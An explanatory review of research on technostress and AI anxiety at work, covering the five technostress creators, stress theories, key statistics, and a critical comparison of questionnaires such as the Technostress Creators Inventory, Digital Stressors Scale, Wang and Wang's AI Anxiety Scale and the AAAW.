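# Technostress and AI anxiety among workers: the stressors, their effects on wellbeing and the scales that measure them

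## What are technostress and AI anxiety?

Technostress is stress from using technology at work or having to adapt to it. AI anxiety is fear or unease about artificial intelligence, including its use, its spread and its effect on one's job. The idea of technostress dates from the early 1980s, when offices were adopting computers. Researchers have returned to it since employers began giving their staff generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request.

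For *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, Högemann, Hein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people aged 26 to 35 whose employers had piloted or adopted generative AI tools. One participant, labelled R&D2, had worked in research and development for a year and a half. R&D2 said small tasks used to provide "a kind of mental break", but now only complex ones were left. After a full day of those, R&D2 said, "I come home after work and cannot really think anymore."

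A stressor is a demand or threat, in this case a day of difficult work with no easy stretches. Appraisal is the worker's judgement of a demand. R&D2 also found it hard to keep up with new AI systems, but put the effort down to "intrinsic motivation" more than to pressure. R&D2 therefore faced two demands from the same technology, and only one was exhausting. Strain is the harm that follows, here the exhaustion in the evening. An outcome is whatever the strain leads to, such as mistakes, sick leave or a resignation, and R&D2 mentioned none of these.

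Researchers use "technostress" to mean different things. Liu, Qu and Zhang (2026), in *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace*, a survey of 290 teachers in Taiwan, treat technostress as the stressor, loneliness at work as the strain and reduced effort as the outcome. In the model in *Twin Threats in Digital Workplace* (Malik, Ali and colleagues, 2025), technostress leads to "IT strain", which damages health. Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich (2019), in *The Technostress Trifecta*, use the term for the whole process from demand to harm, and say that only the parts of that process can be measured. When a survey shows that "technostress" predicts exhaustion, the technostress score usually measures stressors.

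### From Brod's patients to the five technostress creators

The word "technostress" comes from Craig Brod, a psychotherapist who also ran a company called Technostress International. In *Hidden Costs Of Computer Technology*, Brod (1982) described a bank analyst whose managers called them in at six in the evening because a faulty program was about to overpay savers by eight to ten million dollars the next morning. He wrote that technostress occurs where necessary "technological stress" turns into "unnecessary human strain", which is already close to the modern distinction between stressor and strain. In his 1984 book, he gave the definition that people still quote, calling technostress "a modern disease of adaptation" and blaming it on an inability to cope with new computer technologies "in a healthy manner".

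Thornburg (1984), in *Technostress*, a review of Brod's book for a computer magazine, accused Brod of extrapolating from his patients to everyone else, since a therapist is more likely than other people to meet those who adapt badly to change. The objection is fair because patients cannot show how common a problem is. Stephen Harper (1999), in *Managing Technostress in UK Libraries*, published in Ariadne, thought it might be spurious to call technostress a disease. He found no firm evidence of an "epidemic" among librarians but accepted that automation caused them real difficulties.

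Large surveys came later. Tarafdar, Tu and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity*, surveyed computer users in 223 organisations and found that technostress was associated with lower productivity and more role stress, the strain of having too many or incompatible demands at work. Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues (2008), in *The Consequences of Technostress for End Users in Organizations*, surveyed 608 users and distinguished technostress creators, which cause the stress, from technostress inhibitors, which are organisational measures that reduce it. Users who reported higher levels of technostress creators were less satisfied with their jobs and less committed to their employers.

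This work established the five technostress creators that most later studies use. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) describes the form each one takes with AI, and the right-hand column below largely follows that paper.

| Creator | Original meaning | Form under AI |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | Technology makes people work faster and longer | Managers expect more output, and staff have more machine-made output to inspect |
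| Techno-invasion | Constant connection lets work into private life | People study and try out AI in the evening because the working day has no room for it |
| Techno-complexity | People feel their skills fall short and must spend time and effort learning | It takes expertise to instruct the AI, judge its answers and fit them into the work |
| Techno-insecurity | People fear losing their job to automation or to someone who knows the technology better | People fear replacement by AI, the devaluation of their skills, or falling behind |
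| Techno-uncertainty | Constant changes and upgrades unsettle people | Models, features and the rules on their use change rapidly |

The meanings of two of these terms have changed. Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich summarize techno-insecurity as the feeling that other people may know more about new technologies. The version adapted for AI in *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* (2025) puts AI's takeover of human activities first, a worry that training might not relieve even if it resolved the older one. Techno-uncertainty originally meant too many upgrades. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it means the struggle to anticipate what an opaque system will do, which would remain a problem even if the software never changed again. Two surveys can therefore use the same term for different stressors.

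The five stressors don't always occur together. Högemann and colleagues judged from the transcripts that five of their 15 interviewees experienced overload, five complexity, four invasion and four uncertainty. None experienced insecurity, and 13 rejected it outright. We can conclude little about workers in general from 15 young graduates, but the interviews do show that AI can burden people who feel quite safe in their jobs.

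The five creators also do not fully cover the pressures reported in two studies of software workers. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries and found pressure from having to remain accountable for technical work done with AI. Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company, who also raised accountability, along with disrupted craft identity and work that had lost some of its meaning.

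### How a tool becomes a strain

The theory of stress that technostress researchers cite most is the transactional theory of the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, which explains stress by the interaction between a person and a situation. Early scientists had thought of stress as either a reaction of the body or an outside force, and neither view explained why the same event upsets one person but not another. In the transactional theory, a person first judges what is at stake and whether the situation is a threat, a challenge or unimportant, which is called primary appraisal. In secondary appraisal, the person judges what they can do about the situation and what help they have. Coping follows, and then the effects on mind, body and behaviour.

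Another interviewee, R&D4, illustrates the sequence. R&D4 worked on medical projects that required knowing how a model was trained, and felt pressure to keep up (primary appraisal). The job didn't allow a day a week for following developments (secondary appraisal), so R&D4 did the learning in their free time (coping). Someone with the same demand and a weekly study afternoon might have made a different secondary appraisal and kept the learning within working hours.

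Yao and Wang (2026), in *Understanding teachers' technostress creators due to IT use at work*, tested the appraisal step with 265 Chinese teachers, asking about school technology in general rather than AI. The teachers tended to see unreliable equipment, role conflict and interruptions to lessons as threats, but work overload and integrating technology into their teaching as challenges. Teachers who saw a challenge used the technology in more innovative ways, and those who saw a threat avoided it more. The overload result is a problem for any questionnaire that assumes overload is harmful.

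Tests like this have been rare. Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich reviewed 27 articles from two decades of research and found that studies had not examined either kind of appraisal, and that most linked stressors directly to outcomes. Much of the field had used the transactional theory but left out appraisal, the step between stressors and outcomes.

The second common framework is the job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as workload, time pressure and constant checking. Heavy demands eventually exhaust people. Resources, such as autonomy, training and support from colleagues, are the parts that reduce demands, help people reach their goals or help them grow. Resources motivate people, who disengage without them. They also reduce the harm that demands do, so the same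 workload does less damage to someone who controls its order and pace. Researchers can therefore make predictions from a job's demands and resources without knowing how each worker sees the job, which the transactional theory would require. Liu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both use a related theory, conservation of resources, in which people protect their limited energy, time and support, and withdraw from work or colleagues as these run low.

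An AI tool can relieve monotony and speed up a search for information, as Alami and colleagues note, but it can also produce more material that somebody has to verify. Its effect on workers seems to depend a good deal on who gets the time it saves. A marketer in the German-language interviews, MA12, said his employer did not fully know how efficient ChatGPT had made him, so he had more time than he needed. R&D4, by contrast, expected that finishing faster would bring more assignments and that the quality would still have to be kept up.

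The complaint is old. According to Thornburg, Brod had already noticed that managers kept sending letters back to secretaries until there were no mistakes, because word processors made this possible.

Stress can also do good. The physiologist Hans Selye distinguished distress, which is damaging, from eustress, which stimulates a person to meet a challenge. In *Techno-eustress creators*, Tarafdar, Stich and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to technology, using interviews and then surveys of 980 employees in four European countries. They describe four ways technology can motivate people: to become more competent, take more control of their work, draw on colleagues for feedback and support, and make the work more interesting. One of their examples is generative AI that writes correct but standard answers, which pushes users to learn their subject well enough to ask it better questions.

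Eustress still involves a demand, which researchers sometimes overlook. Högemann and colleagues classified 35 passages as positive stress, and the largest group, 14, concerned work becoming simpler. Simpler work is a welcome relief, but it isn't a demand. R&D2, who found AI hard to follow but still wanted to follow it, is a better example of eustress.

Sari, Dahlan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Induced Technostress*, found both distress and eustress in a review of 32 studies. Distress generally appeared where people saw the demands of AI as excessive, uncontrollable or a threat to their position, and eustress where they saw the demands as manageable or meaningful. Most of the studies were cross-sectional, measuring everything at one time, so they cannot show whether these perceptions came before the stress or after it. Workers who were already thriving may have viewed AI more favourably.

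### AI anxiety, anxiety disorders and realistic worry

AI anxiety is an emotion that a person can have without using AI, whereas technostress comes from technology that the person has to use or adapt to. One interviewee, R&D3, said that articles about AI replacing programmers "can make you question your own skills". Another, R&D4, experienced four of the five technostress creators but did not feel that their job was threatened.

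Technostress and AI anxiety overlap at techno-insecurity, and researchers treat the overlap differently. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* groups the two together as strain that often stems from job insecurity and fear of obsolete skills. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite research that separates them and finds an association between them. Separating them is more useful, but if one questionnaire counts fear of replacement as a stressor and another counts it as anxiety, part of the association comes from measuring the same fear twice. AI anxiety can also be either an effect or a cause of strain. Months of struggling with a tool may produce it, and it may itself keep someone awake.

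AI anxiety is different from an anxiety disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines generalised anxiety disorder as excessive worry about a number of things, on more days than not for at least six months. The person finds the worry hard to control, and it causes marked distress or interferes with ordinary life. A clinician has to establish that someone meets these criteria. A high score on a questionnaire about AI is not a diagnosis, and most people who dislike the thought of AI in their office are not ill.

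Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may be right. MA14, a marketer who used to work with transcription agencies, thought AI would make the agencies redundant fairly soon. A transcriber who agreed with him and worried about it would be responding sensibly to the market. Researchers who study job insecurity separate the perceived threat of losing a job (cognitive) from the worry about it (affective). Two people can both put their risk at one in four and worry about it to very different degrees. Counselling may help the more worried person, but it does not change either person's risk of losing their job.

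### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and the same few statistics recur.

A **correlation** (*r*) measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If overload and exhaustion correlate at 0.30, people with more overload tend to be more exhausted, but there are many exceptions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, here 9%. By a rough convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is moderate and 0.5 is large.

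A **standardised coefficient** (β) is similar but takes other measured variables into account. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. A β of 0.30 means that when the stressor is one standard deviation higher, and the other variables in the analysis stay the same, exhaustion is 0.30 standard deviations higher. Variables the researchers left out can still distort the coefficient. Where a mediator (an intermediate step) links two variables, researchers multiply the coefficients along the path to get the indirect effect. For example, if the coefficient is 0.50 from overload to exhaustion and 0.40 from exhaustion to wanting to quit, the indirect effect is 0.20.

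An **odds ratio** compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two groups. If 20% of one group have burnout, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means the second group's odds are 0.50, so about 33% of them have burnout. It is easy to misread this as doubling the percentage to 40%. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

A **factor** is a set of questions whose answers rise and fall together, which suggests that they tap one underlying thing. **Reliability** is the consistency of a scale. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, normally falls between 0 and 1, and researchers tend to accept 0.70 or more. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* among them, its standardised form is

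α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A scale can become more reliable just by getting longer. If the average correlation between questions is 0.40, five questions give a reliability of 0.77 and ten give 0.87. A scale can also be highly consistent while measuring the wrong thing.

**Model fit** is how well a proposed set of links between variables reproduces the correlations in the data. Common cutoffs are a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.90 or 0.95 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of no more than 0.06 or 0.08. Good fit does not show which variable causes which, because a chain from overload to exhaustion to wanting to quit fits a cross-sectional survey exactly as well as the same chain in reverse.

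## How is technostress measured, and do the scales fit AI?

Researchers usually measure technostress by asking people whether they agree with statements about the technology they use. Ragu-Nathan and colleagues published the main questionnaire in 2008, in *The Consequences of Technostress for End Users in Organizations*. It predates ChatGPT by 14 years but still shapes research on AI. Sari and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed generally measured the stressors of AI with the classic dimensions, such as overload, complexity, insecurity and uncertainty.

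### The technostress creators questionnaire

The questionnaire has 23 statements, or items, divided into five subscales of three to five items, one for each technostress creator. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a researcher can average the ratings within each subscale to get five scores. *Measuring Work Demands and Resources of Digitalisation* (Cianci, Weibel and Elfering, 2024) notes that researchers commonly combine these into a single technostress score.

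The single score doesn't show how a worker scored on each subscale. The table gives a paraphrased item from each subscale and the average scores of two invented workers, Nadia and Tom.

| Subscale | Typical item, paraphrased | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | Technology pushes me to do more work than I can manage | 5 | 1 |
| Techno-invasion | Technology keeps me in touch with work during my holidays | 4 | 2 |
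| Techno-complexity | I don't understand the technology well enough to do my job properly | 3 | 3 |
| Techno-insecurity | I live with the threat that new technology will cost me my job | 1 | 5 |
| Techno-uncertainty | The software at my workplace never stops changing | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **15** |

Suppose Nadia and Tom get the same total score on a technostress scale. Nadia has too much work and answers messages on holiday, but she feels safe in her job. Tom has time to spare but expects to lose his job. An employer who saw only the totals would think they had the same problem. Giving them both less work would help Nadia, but it might make Tom more afraid of losing his job.

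Real groups can also have similar total scores but differ on individual stressors. In *Cross-context Validation of a Technostress Scale for the Aging Workforce*, Comotti, Fattori and colleagues (2025) surveyed 470 Italian workers over 50 with a different questionnaire, with totals from 5 to 25. Office staff and manual workers had similar average totals (12.7 and 13.1), but manual workers scored higher on overload (2.6 against 2.1) and office staff scored higher on invasion (2.7 against 2.3).

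High reliability doesn't justify relying on the total score, because a scale with many items can have a high Cronbach's alpha even when the items are only moderately correlated. *A study on the relationship between digital leadership, digital self-efficacy* surveyed 352 people and reported an alpha of 0.937 for the 23 items together. By the formula in the previous section, 23 items reach that alpha with an average correlation of only 0.39 with one another.

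In *The Digital Stressors Scale*, Fischer, Reuter and Riedl (2021) gave American workers the 2008 questionnaire and a new one of their own. The invasion and uncertainty subscales correlated at 0.36, so they shared about 13% of their variation. Invasion and overload correlated at 0.73 and shared over half. People who have too much work because of technology also tend to take it home, and these two subscales may partly measure the same experience.

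Rossi, Beccia and colleagues (2025), in *Italian Technostress Creators Scale*, found that overload and invasion merged into one factor when they translated the questionnaire. They point out that validations in China, Brazil, Peru and Chile had kept the original factors. Their own study is too small to overturn those results, with 90 participants where many researchers recommend at least 200 to 300. It also used the same 90 people both to find the factors and to confirm them.

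Their fit figures also conflict with each other. Researchers can calculate the RMSEA, the measure of misfit introduced earlier, from the number of people (*N*) and the ratio of a model's chi-square statistic to its degrees of freedom:

RMSEA = √((χ²/df − 1) / (*N* − 1))

Rossi and colleagues report a ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom of 4.02. With 90 people, that gives an RMSEA of about 0.18, which is far too high for an acceptable fit, but they report 0.057, which would be a good fit. Either the ratio or the reported RMSEA is probably a mistake.

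### What newer scales added and dropped

Questionnaires about technology go out of date. Richard Hudiburg's Computer Hassles Scale, an early example, had items about cash machines and library scanners. He removed them in a later version because people had got used to both.

For *Is the Technostress Creators Inventory Still an Up-To-Date Measurement Instrument?*, Fischer, Pehböck and Riedl (2019) interviewed 75 employees of four Austrian companies about the 2008 questionnaire's five technostress creators and three other stressors: unreliable technology, monitoring and cyberbullying. Averaged across the companies, 74% had found unreliable technology stressful, a higher share than for any of the five creators. Overload came next at 67%, while 31% had found monitoring stressful and only 14% insecurity.

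The questionnaire therefore had no subscale for the most common stressor, and insecurity was the rarest of the five it did cover. But the interviews date from 2017 and 2018, so the figure for insecurity is a poor guide to how workers feel now. Even then it reached 33% at a passenger transport company, where bus drivers feared that computers would replace them. One 55-year-old driver was certain this would happen but expected to be gone by then.

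The Digital Stressors Scale was the follow-up. Its developers wrote 138 items on 15 stressors, surveyed 1,998 American workers and kept 50 items on ten stressors, each with an alpha between 0.80 and 0.92. Unreliability now has a subscale, with items on breakdowns, slow responses and time lost to malfunctions. The developers dropped five stressors, including boredom and lack of control, because the items did not meet their standards for statistical consistency. This does not show that boredom or lack of control is harmless.

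Complexity and unreliability correlated at 0.81 in this survey, so workers did not clearly separate their own difficulty using the technology from faults in the technology itself. Generative AI probably makes the distinction even harder, because when a chatbot gives a useless answer, the user often cannot tell whether the instruction or the model caused it.

Cianci and colleagues developed the ICT Resources and Stressors Scale (ICT stands for information and communication technology). Three of its four subscales measure resources: having a say in technological change, having control over the technology, and having good, up-to-date equipment. The only stressor it measures is telepressure, the urge to answer work messages at once. They excluded techno-overload and techno-insecurity before the survey because they wanted topics that applied to most occupations and that common stress questionnaires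 did not already cover. The survey included complexity, uncertainty and monitoring, but the final scale does not. An employer could use its 16 items to find out whether staff feel consulted about a new AI tool, but the items don't measure whether staff fear it.

The techno-eustress creators scale measures the good kind of stress. Tarafdar and colleagues began every item by stating that technology at work challenges the person in a positive way and motivates them to do something, such as improve their methods or set priorities. They drafted 21 items and kept them all after 28 executives sorted them well enough into the four intended groups. However, someone whose methods have improved without any feeling of challenge cannot clearly agree or disagree with such an item. The shared opening also builds a favourable appraisal into the answer, just as "more work than I can manage" builds in an unfavourable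 one, so neither scale can test the appraisal step of the transactional theory.

Two Italian scales were tested on much larger samples. *The Emerging Technology-related Stressors Scale* covers the demands of technology, privacy and monitoring, employability, and social contact through technology. Its developers found these four factors among 3,374 employees and then confirmed them among 852 employees of another firm, a separate test that Rossi and colleagues did not run. For *A new scale to assess technostress levels in an Italian banking context*, Porcari, Ricciardi and Orfei (2023) surveyed 2,586 employees, but all of them worked in banking.

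### Two scales that are not what they seem

Colledani, Barbaranelli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Technostress in Everyday Life*, tested 68 items on 602 members of the general public and kept 20. These items form four factors: overload and invasion, complexity and uncertainty, insecurity and privacy, and relationships and isolation. Overload and invasion merged, as they did in Rossi and colleagues' much smaller sample, but the participants in this study were answering about daily life.

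This scale has 20 items, and Colledani and colleagues designed it for technology in everyday life. A working paper, *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), describes it instead as a 16-item scale adapted for AI contexts. Anyone who relies on that description could wrongly cite the scale as a validated measure of stress from AI at work.

The Italian questionnaire that Comotti and colleagues published in 2025 for older workers adapts a scale that the researcher Galit Nimrod designed for older adults. They translated her 14 items and changed each one to refer to technology at work. They then tested the reworded scale, which researchers who adapt a scale don't always do. A single-factor model fitted very badly (CFI 0.44). Nimrod's five factors fitted acceptably (CFI 0.94), and adding an overall factor to the five improved the fit (CFI 0.98).

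The test also showed that one subscale was weak. Inclusion, the feeling of being inferior to younger users, had an alpha of 0.62, below the researchers' standard of 0.70. In their abstract, Comotti and colleagues nevertheless put the coefficients above 0.75. Inclusion was the least reliable of the five subscales, yet it produced the survey's most striking result, the highest average score.

| Scale | Items and factors | Validation sample | Main result |
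|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-eustress creators (Tarafdar and colleagues) | 21 draft items, 4 factors | European employees: 341, 175, 121 (surveyed twice) and 400 | Four factors under one overall factor |
| Digital Stressors Scale (Fischer and colleagues) | 50 items, 10 factors | 1,998 US workers | Alpha 0.80 to 0.92 |
| ICT Resources and Stressors Scale (Cianci and colleagues) | 16 items, 4 factors | 375 employees in Switzerland | Predicted health and job attitudes beyond general stressors and resources |
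| *The Emerging Technology-related Stressors Scale* | Pool of 21 items, 4 factors | 3,374 and 852 Italian employees | Same factors in both samples |
| Work-Related Technostress Questionnaire (Porcari and colleagues) | 17 items, 4 factors | 2,586 Italian bank employees | CFI 0.985, RMSEA 0.071 |
| Everyday Life Technostress Scale (Colledani and colleagues) | 20 items, 4 factors | 602 members of the public | Similar structure across gender and two age groups |
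| Nimrod's scale, adapted for work (Comotti and colleagues) | 14 items, 5 factors | 470 Italian workers over 50 | CFI 0.94, RMSEA 0.06 for five factors |

Every scale in the table is about digital technology in general, so a good fit among bank employees answering about their computers doesn't show how the same items would work if they were about AI.

### Replacing "technology" with "AI"

The quickest way to make an AI scale is to reword the 2008 items. De Souza Santos and colleagues did this for their survey of software professionals, keeping the five technostress creators but changing the items to refer to AI and software development. Three professionals piloted the questionnaire and commented on its clarity, wording, flow and length. A pilot this small can catch confusing sentences, but it cannot show whether the items still form five factors. The researchers may still test this, as they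 have so far analysed only the written answers and were still collecting responses for the statistical part.

Researchers have good reasons to reword existing technostress items for AI. They have studied the five technostress creators for years, and familiar items let them compare AI with earlier technology. A team that writes entirely new items loses that comparison and may produce worse questions.

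But the comparison only works if the items keep their meaning, and some of them probably don't. In the original, "this technology" is a system the person uses at work. "AI" could be a chatbot they chose to use, scheduling software their employer imposed, or something they read about in the news. A roofer who has never used an AI tool can say whether AI threatens their job, but can't sensibly answer an item about struggling to understand the AI they work with. If the roofer ticks "strongly disagree", the researcher records low complexity, even though the question did not apply.

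The complexity items also imply that the difficulty comes from the user's lack of knowledge. That makes more sense for accounting software, which a person can learn from a course or a manual, than for a language model, because even an expert user may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. An expert worker could truthfully disagree that they know too little, and would then get a low complexity score despite finding the tool very frustrating.

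If a company's staff average 2.8 on the original questionnaire and 3.3 on the AI version, AI may be more stressful than their other software, or people may just be more likely to agree with the new wording. To tell which, researchers would have to give both versions to the same people, check that the factors match, and ask some of them what they were thinking of when they answered.

### Scales written for AI from the start

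Questionnaire items about AI are older than generative AI. Cadieux, Cadieux and colleagues (2020), in *Techno(Stress) and Techno(Distress)*, interviewed 22 Quebec lawyers in 2016 and heard worries about being replaced by robots. They wrote four items on insecurity due to AI and tested them on 1,825 lawyers in 2018, as part of a longer technostress questionnaire. The four items had an alpha of 0.965, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87 between items and suggests that the lawyers were answering much the same question four times. The full questionnaire had a CFI of 0.878, below the researchers' own threshold for fit of more than 0.90.

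The interviews also led to items about clients who arrive with wrong legal information from the internet. Lawyers then have to spend time correcting it and establishing their own credibility. This stressor comes from other people's use of technology, so a questionnaire about the lawyer's own tools would miss it. Chatbots that give legal advice may well have made the problem more common.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) describes a newer prototype with 13 items. One of its five subscales, "AI Adaptation Stress", measures stress from interacting with AI, and the others measure worries about competence, jobs, privacy and AI consciousness. Its developers built it using answers that a language model generated in place of human respondents, and they plan to validate it on people. Simulation may be an inexpensive way to discard bad items, but it cannot show that the remaining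 items measure stress in workers, because no worker has answered them.

Espinal Maya proposes a broader measure, a 36-item index of how well an employer designs work around AI, including who has the authority to make decisions and how the arrangement affects staff. Some items are for managers to answer. Espinal Maya says the index is still a proposal and has not been tested with respondents.

None of these is a validated questionnaire for the full range of stressors that AI creates at work. The lawyers' subscale is supported by data but covers only the fear of replacement, which overlaps with the AI anxiety scales in the next section.

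### Unpredictable output, checking and opacity

The biggest gap in the reworded questionnaires is that none of the five technostress creators covers unpredictable output. A generative AI tool can give different answers to the same question, and it can state something false as fluently as something true. Techno-uncertainty comes closest to covering this, but its original items are about upgrades and new software.

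The unreliability items in the Digital Stressors Scale only partly solve the problem, because they concern faults that users notice, such as a crash or a long wait. An invented legal citation causes no delay, so a user may not notice it. An older scale by Ayyagari and colleagues is a closer fit. *Technostress and academic motivation*, a study of university students, used a 17-item version with three items on reliability, including one on whether technology behaves consistently. Researchers could start from these items to measure the problem in AI.

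The duty to verify AI output is also missing from the rating scales. In the survey of software professionals, respondents to the open questions raised both checking AI output and remaining accountable for it. The questionnaire had eight sections, including AI dependence, career insecurity and competitive pressure, but none was specifically about checking or accountability.

Overload items capture some of this work, since checking takes time, but they don't capture the responsibility. A pharmacist who checks only six AI-drafted dosage notes a day would score low on overload, even while knowing that one missed error could kill a patient. Someone who checks 200 harmless product descriptions would score high. Hiring another person would help with the product descriptions, but the pharmacist might need a second signature or clearer rules about who is to blame.

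There is no settled technostress category for opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer. A researcher could treat it as complexity, because the system is hard to understand, or as uncertainty, as *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* did.

Employers can create another stressor by expecting staff to use AI. De Souza Santos and colleagues mention "tokenmaxxing", in which people increase their visible use of AI to look productive or to appear to follow company policy. A questionnaire item about overload might measure the extra work but not the need to be seen using the tool.

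Adding items for all of this would make questionnaires longer but not necessarily better. New items are useful if they predict exhaustion or other harm beyond what the old items already predict. Cianci and colleagues ran this kind of test by checking their scale against general measures of stress at work. If items on checking, opacity and unpredictable output passed the test, studies that used only the reworded questionnaire would probably have underestimated the strain of working with AI.

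## How are AI anxiety and the fear of replacement measured?

Unlike most technostress questionnaires, AI anxiety questionnaires make sense even to someone who has never used an AI tool. However, the anxiety they measure may have little to do with work, because a high score can come from fear of malfunctioning machines or humanoid robots as well as fear of losing one's job.

### Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale

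Many studies of workers use the scale from Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022), which some papers cite as 2019, the year it first appeared online. Wang and Wang knew of no earlier scale for AI anxiety, so they wrote a generic one and tested it on 301 respondents. They first used it to predict how motivated people were to learn. They define AI anxiety as "anxiety or fear that inhibits an individual from interacting with AI". This definition poorly fits workers who dread AI but have to use it, such as a translator who corrects its drafts all day.

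The scale has 21 items in four factors, and people usually rate each item from 1 to 7. Learning (eight items) is anxiety about learning to understand and use AI. Job replacement (six items) is mainly the fear that AI will replace people. Sociotechnical blindness (four items) is the fear that people will misuse AI, or that it will malfunction or act on its own. The name refers to overlooking the people and institutions behind AI, which makes the machines seem more independent than they are. AI configuration (three items) is unease about humanlike AI. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" as an example.

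The name "AI configuration" has caused confusion, and two studies of nursing students that used the scale describe this factor differently. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* describes it as concern about AI failing or malfunctioning. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* describes it as anxiety about operating, configuring and maintaining AI systems. A hospital that relied on the second description might give nurses technical training when they are actually anxious about robots that look human.

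The job replacement factor has a more serious problem. In *Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)*, Roll, De Witte and Wang (2023) found that only two of the factor's six items were about AI taking jobs. Two others concern dependence on AI and the loss of reasoning skills, one concerns society becoming lazier, and one AI replacing humans. A teacher who thinks chatbots make pupils lazy could therefore score fairly high without worrying about their own job. Even the two items about jobs may not be about the respondent's own, since one is about AI replacing "someone's job".

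*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* reports that Wang and Wang's original alphas were very high, at 0.964 for the whole scale and 0.974 for learning. By the formula given earlier, an alpha of 0.974 means that the eight learning items correlate at about 0.82 on average, so they come close to repeating one question. The learning items were much less consistent in the second study of nursing students, where their alpha was only 0.473, which implies an average correlation of about 0.10. The total score still had an alpha of 0.923, so a researcher who checked only the total would have missed the problem with the learning items.

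The four factors fit the data from students moderately well. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* tested them on university music students and found a CFI of 0.918 and an RMSEA of 0.076. The first study of nursing students found a CFI of 0.91 and an RMSEA of 0.07. These figures meet the looser of the usual cutoffs but not the stricter ones. There is less evidence from workers. The study of university teachers found the four factors in a pilot sample. *How does organizational AI adoption affect employees’ job crafting behaviors* gave employees all 21 items but reported only one score, with an alpha of 0.97.

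Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak (2025) built a new 20-item scale with the same name as the earlier one, so their paper, *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, does not supply the missing confirmatory test. The new scale's four factors are concern about the accuracy of AI output, fear of committing plagiarism, lack of institutional guidelines, and fear of losing research skills. The researchers surveyed 219 people at Taif University in Saudi Arabia, 186 of them graduate students, and described the fit as marginal (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.08). Two of the 20 items in their published list have identical wording.

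Unlike the technostress questionnaires, this scale has an item about feeling uneasy because one doesn't know how to assess the accuracy of AI tools, and several items about the absence of clear rules. A researcher could adapt these for lawyers or accountants who check AI drafts, but would need to test the adapted items again.

The abbreviation AIAS stands for both of these scales and also for the AI Attitude Scale, which Grassini presents in *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* as a brief measure of general attitudes. A paper that reports "AIAS scores" could mean any of the three.

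Researchers also change the length of Wang and Wang's scale. *Mental health practitioners’ perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies* used 18 items, leaving out those on AI configuration. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* used only five items, on learning and job replacement, but still called the result AI anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a review pooling several studies' results, accepted both 21-item and 16-item versions.

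The answer options also differ. The music students answered each item from 1 to 7, so their totals could range from 21 to 147. The nursing students in the first study answered from 1 to 5, giving a range of 21 to 105. A total of 63 is the midpoint of the nursing students' range but well below the midpoint of the music students' range, where it means an average answer of 3 out of 7.

### Attitudes towards AI Application at Work

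Park, Woo and Kim (2024) developed a scale specifically for the workplace, the Attitudes towards Artificial intelligence Application at Work (AAAW). *Attitudes towards artificial intelligence at work* reports data from three independent samples, 2,841 people in total. The final scale has 25 items and six dimensions, which together make up one overall attitude.

Kim and Park (2024), in *Korean workers’ attitudes towards artificial intelligence application at work*, developed a 27-item Korean version of the American scale. They started with 67 items, including all 25 American ones, and surveyed 235, 400 and then 300 workers. They found the same six dimensions as in the American scale, but the items differed somewhat.

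| Dimension | Meaning | Korean version |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanlikeness | AI has human traits such as feelings and free will | 5 items, with a new one on AI having a mind of its own |
| Perceived adaptability | AI can learn and adapt | 4 items |
| Perceived quality | AI works reliably and gives good information | 5 items, three of them on fairness in place of items on information |
| AI use anxiety | Using AI at work is unsettling or may do harm | 5 items |
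| Job insecurity | AI may replace the worker or damage their career | 4 items |
| Personal utility | AI is useful and satisfying to work with | 4 items, without the American one on greater control over work |

Kim and Park attribute these differences to culture, suggesting for example that Koreans give more weight to fairness when they judge AI. But they didn't give both versions to workers in both countries, so some differences may instead come from translation or from the researchers' choice of which similar items to delete.

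Only two of the six dimensions are about fear, so a total AAAW score is not a measure of anxiety. The Korean results also support a total score less than the American ones do. In the Korean data, a model with six related dimensions fitted acceptably (CFI 0.935), but a model that grouped them under a single overall attitude fitted worse (CFI 0.885).

AI use anxiety and job insecurity are easy to confuse. The Korean items on AI use anxiety include feeling tense when using AI in front of other people, finding it awkward to talk to an AI, and expecting something bad to happen if people rely on it too much. The job insecurity items are about being replaced. A worker can score high on either measure and low on the other. For example, an accountant who enjoys using AI but expects it to take their job would score low on AI use anxiety and high on job insecurity.

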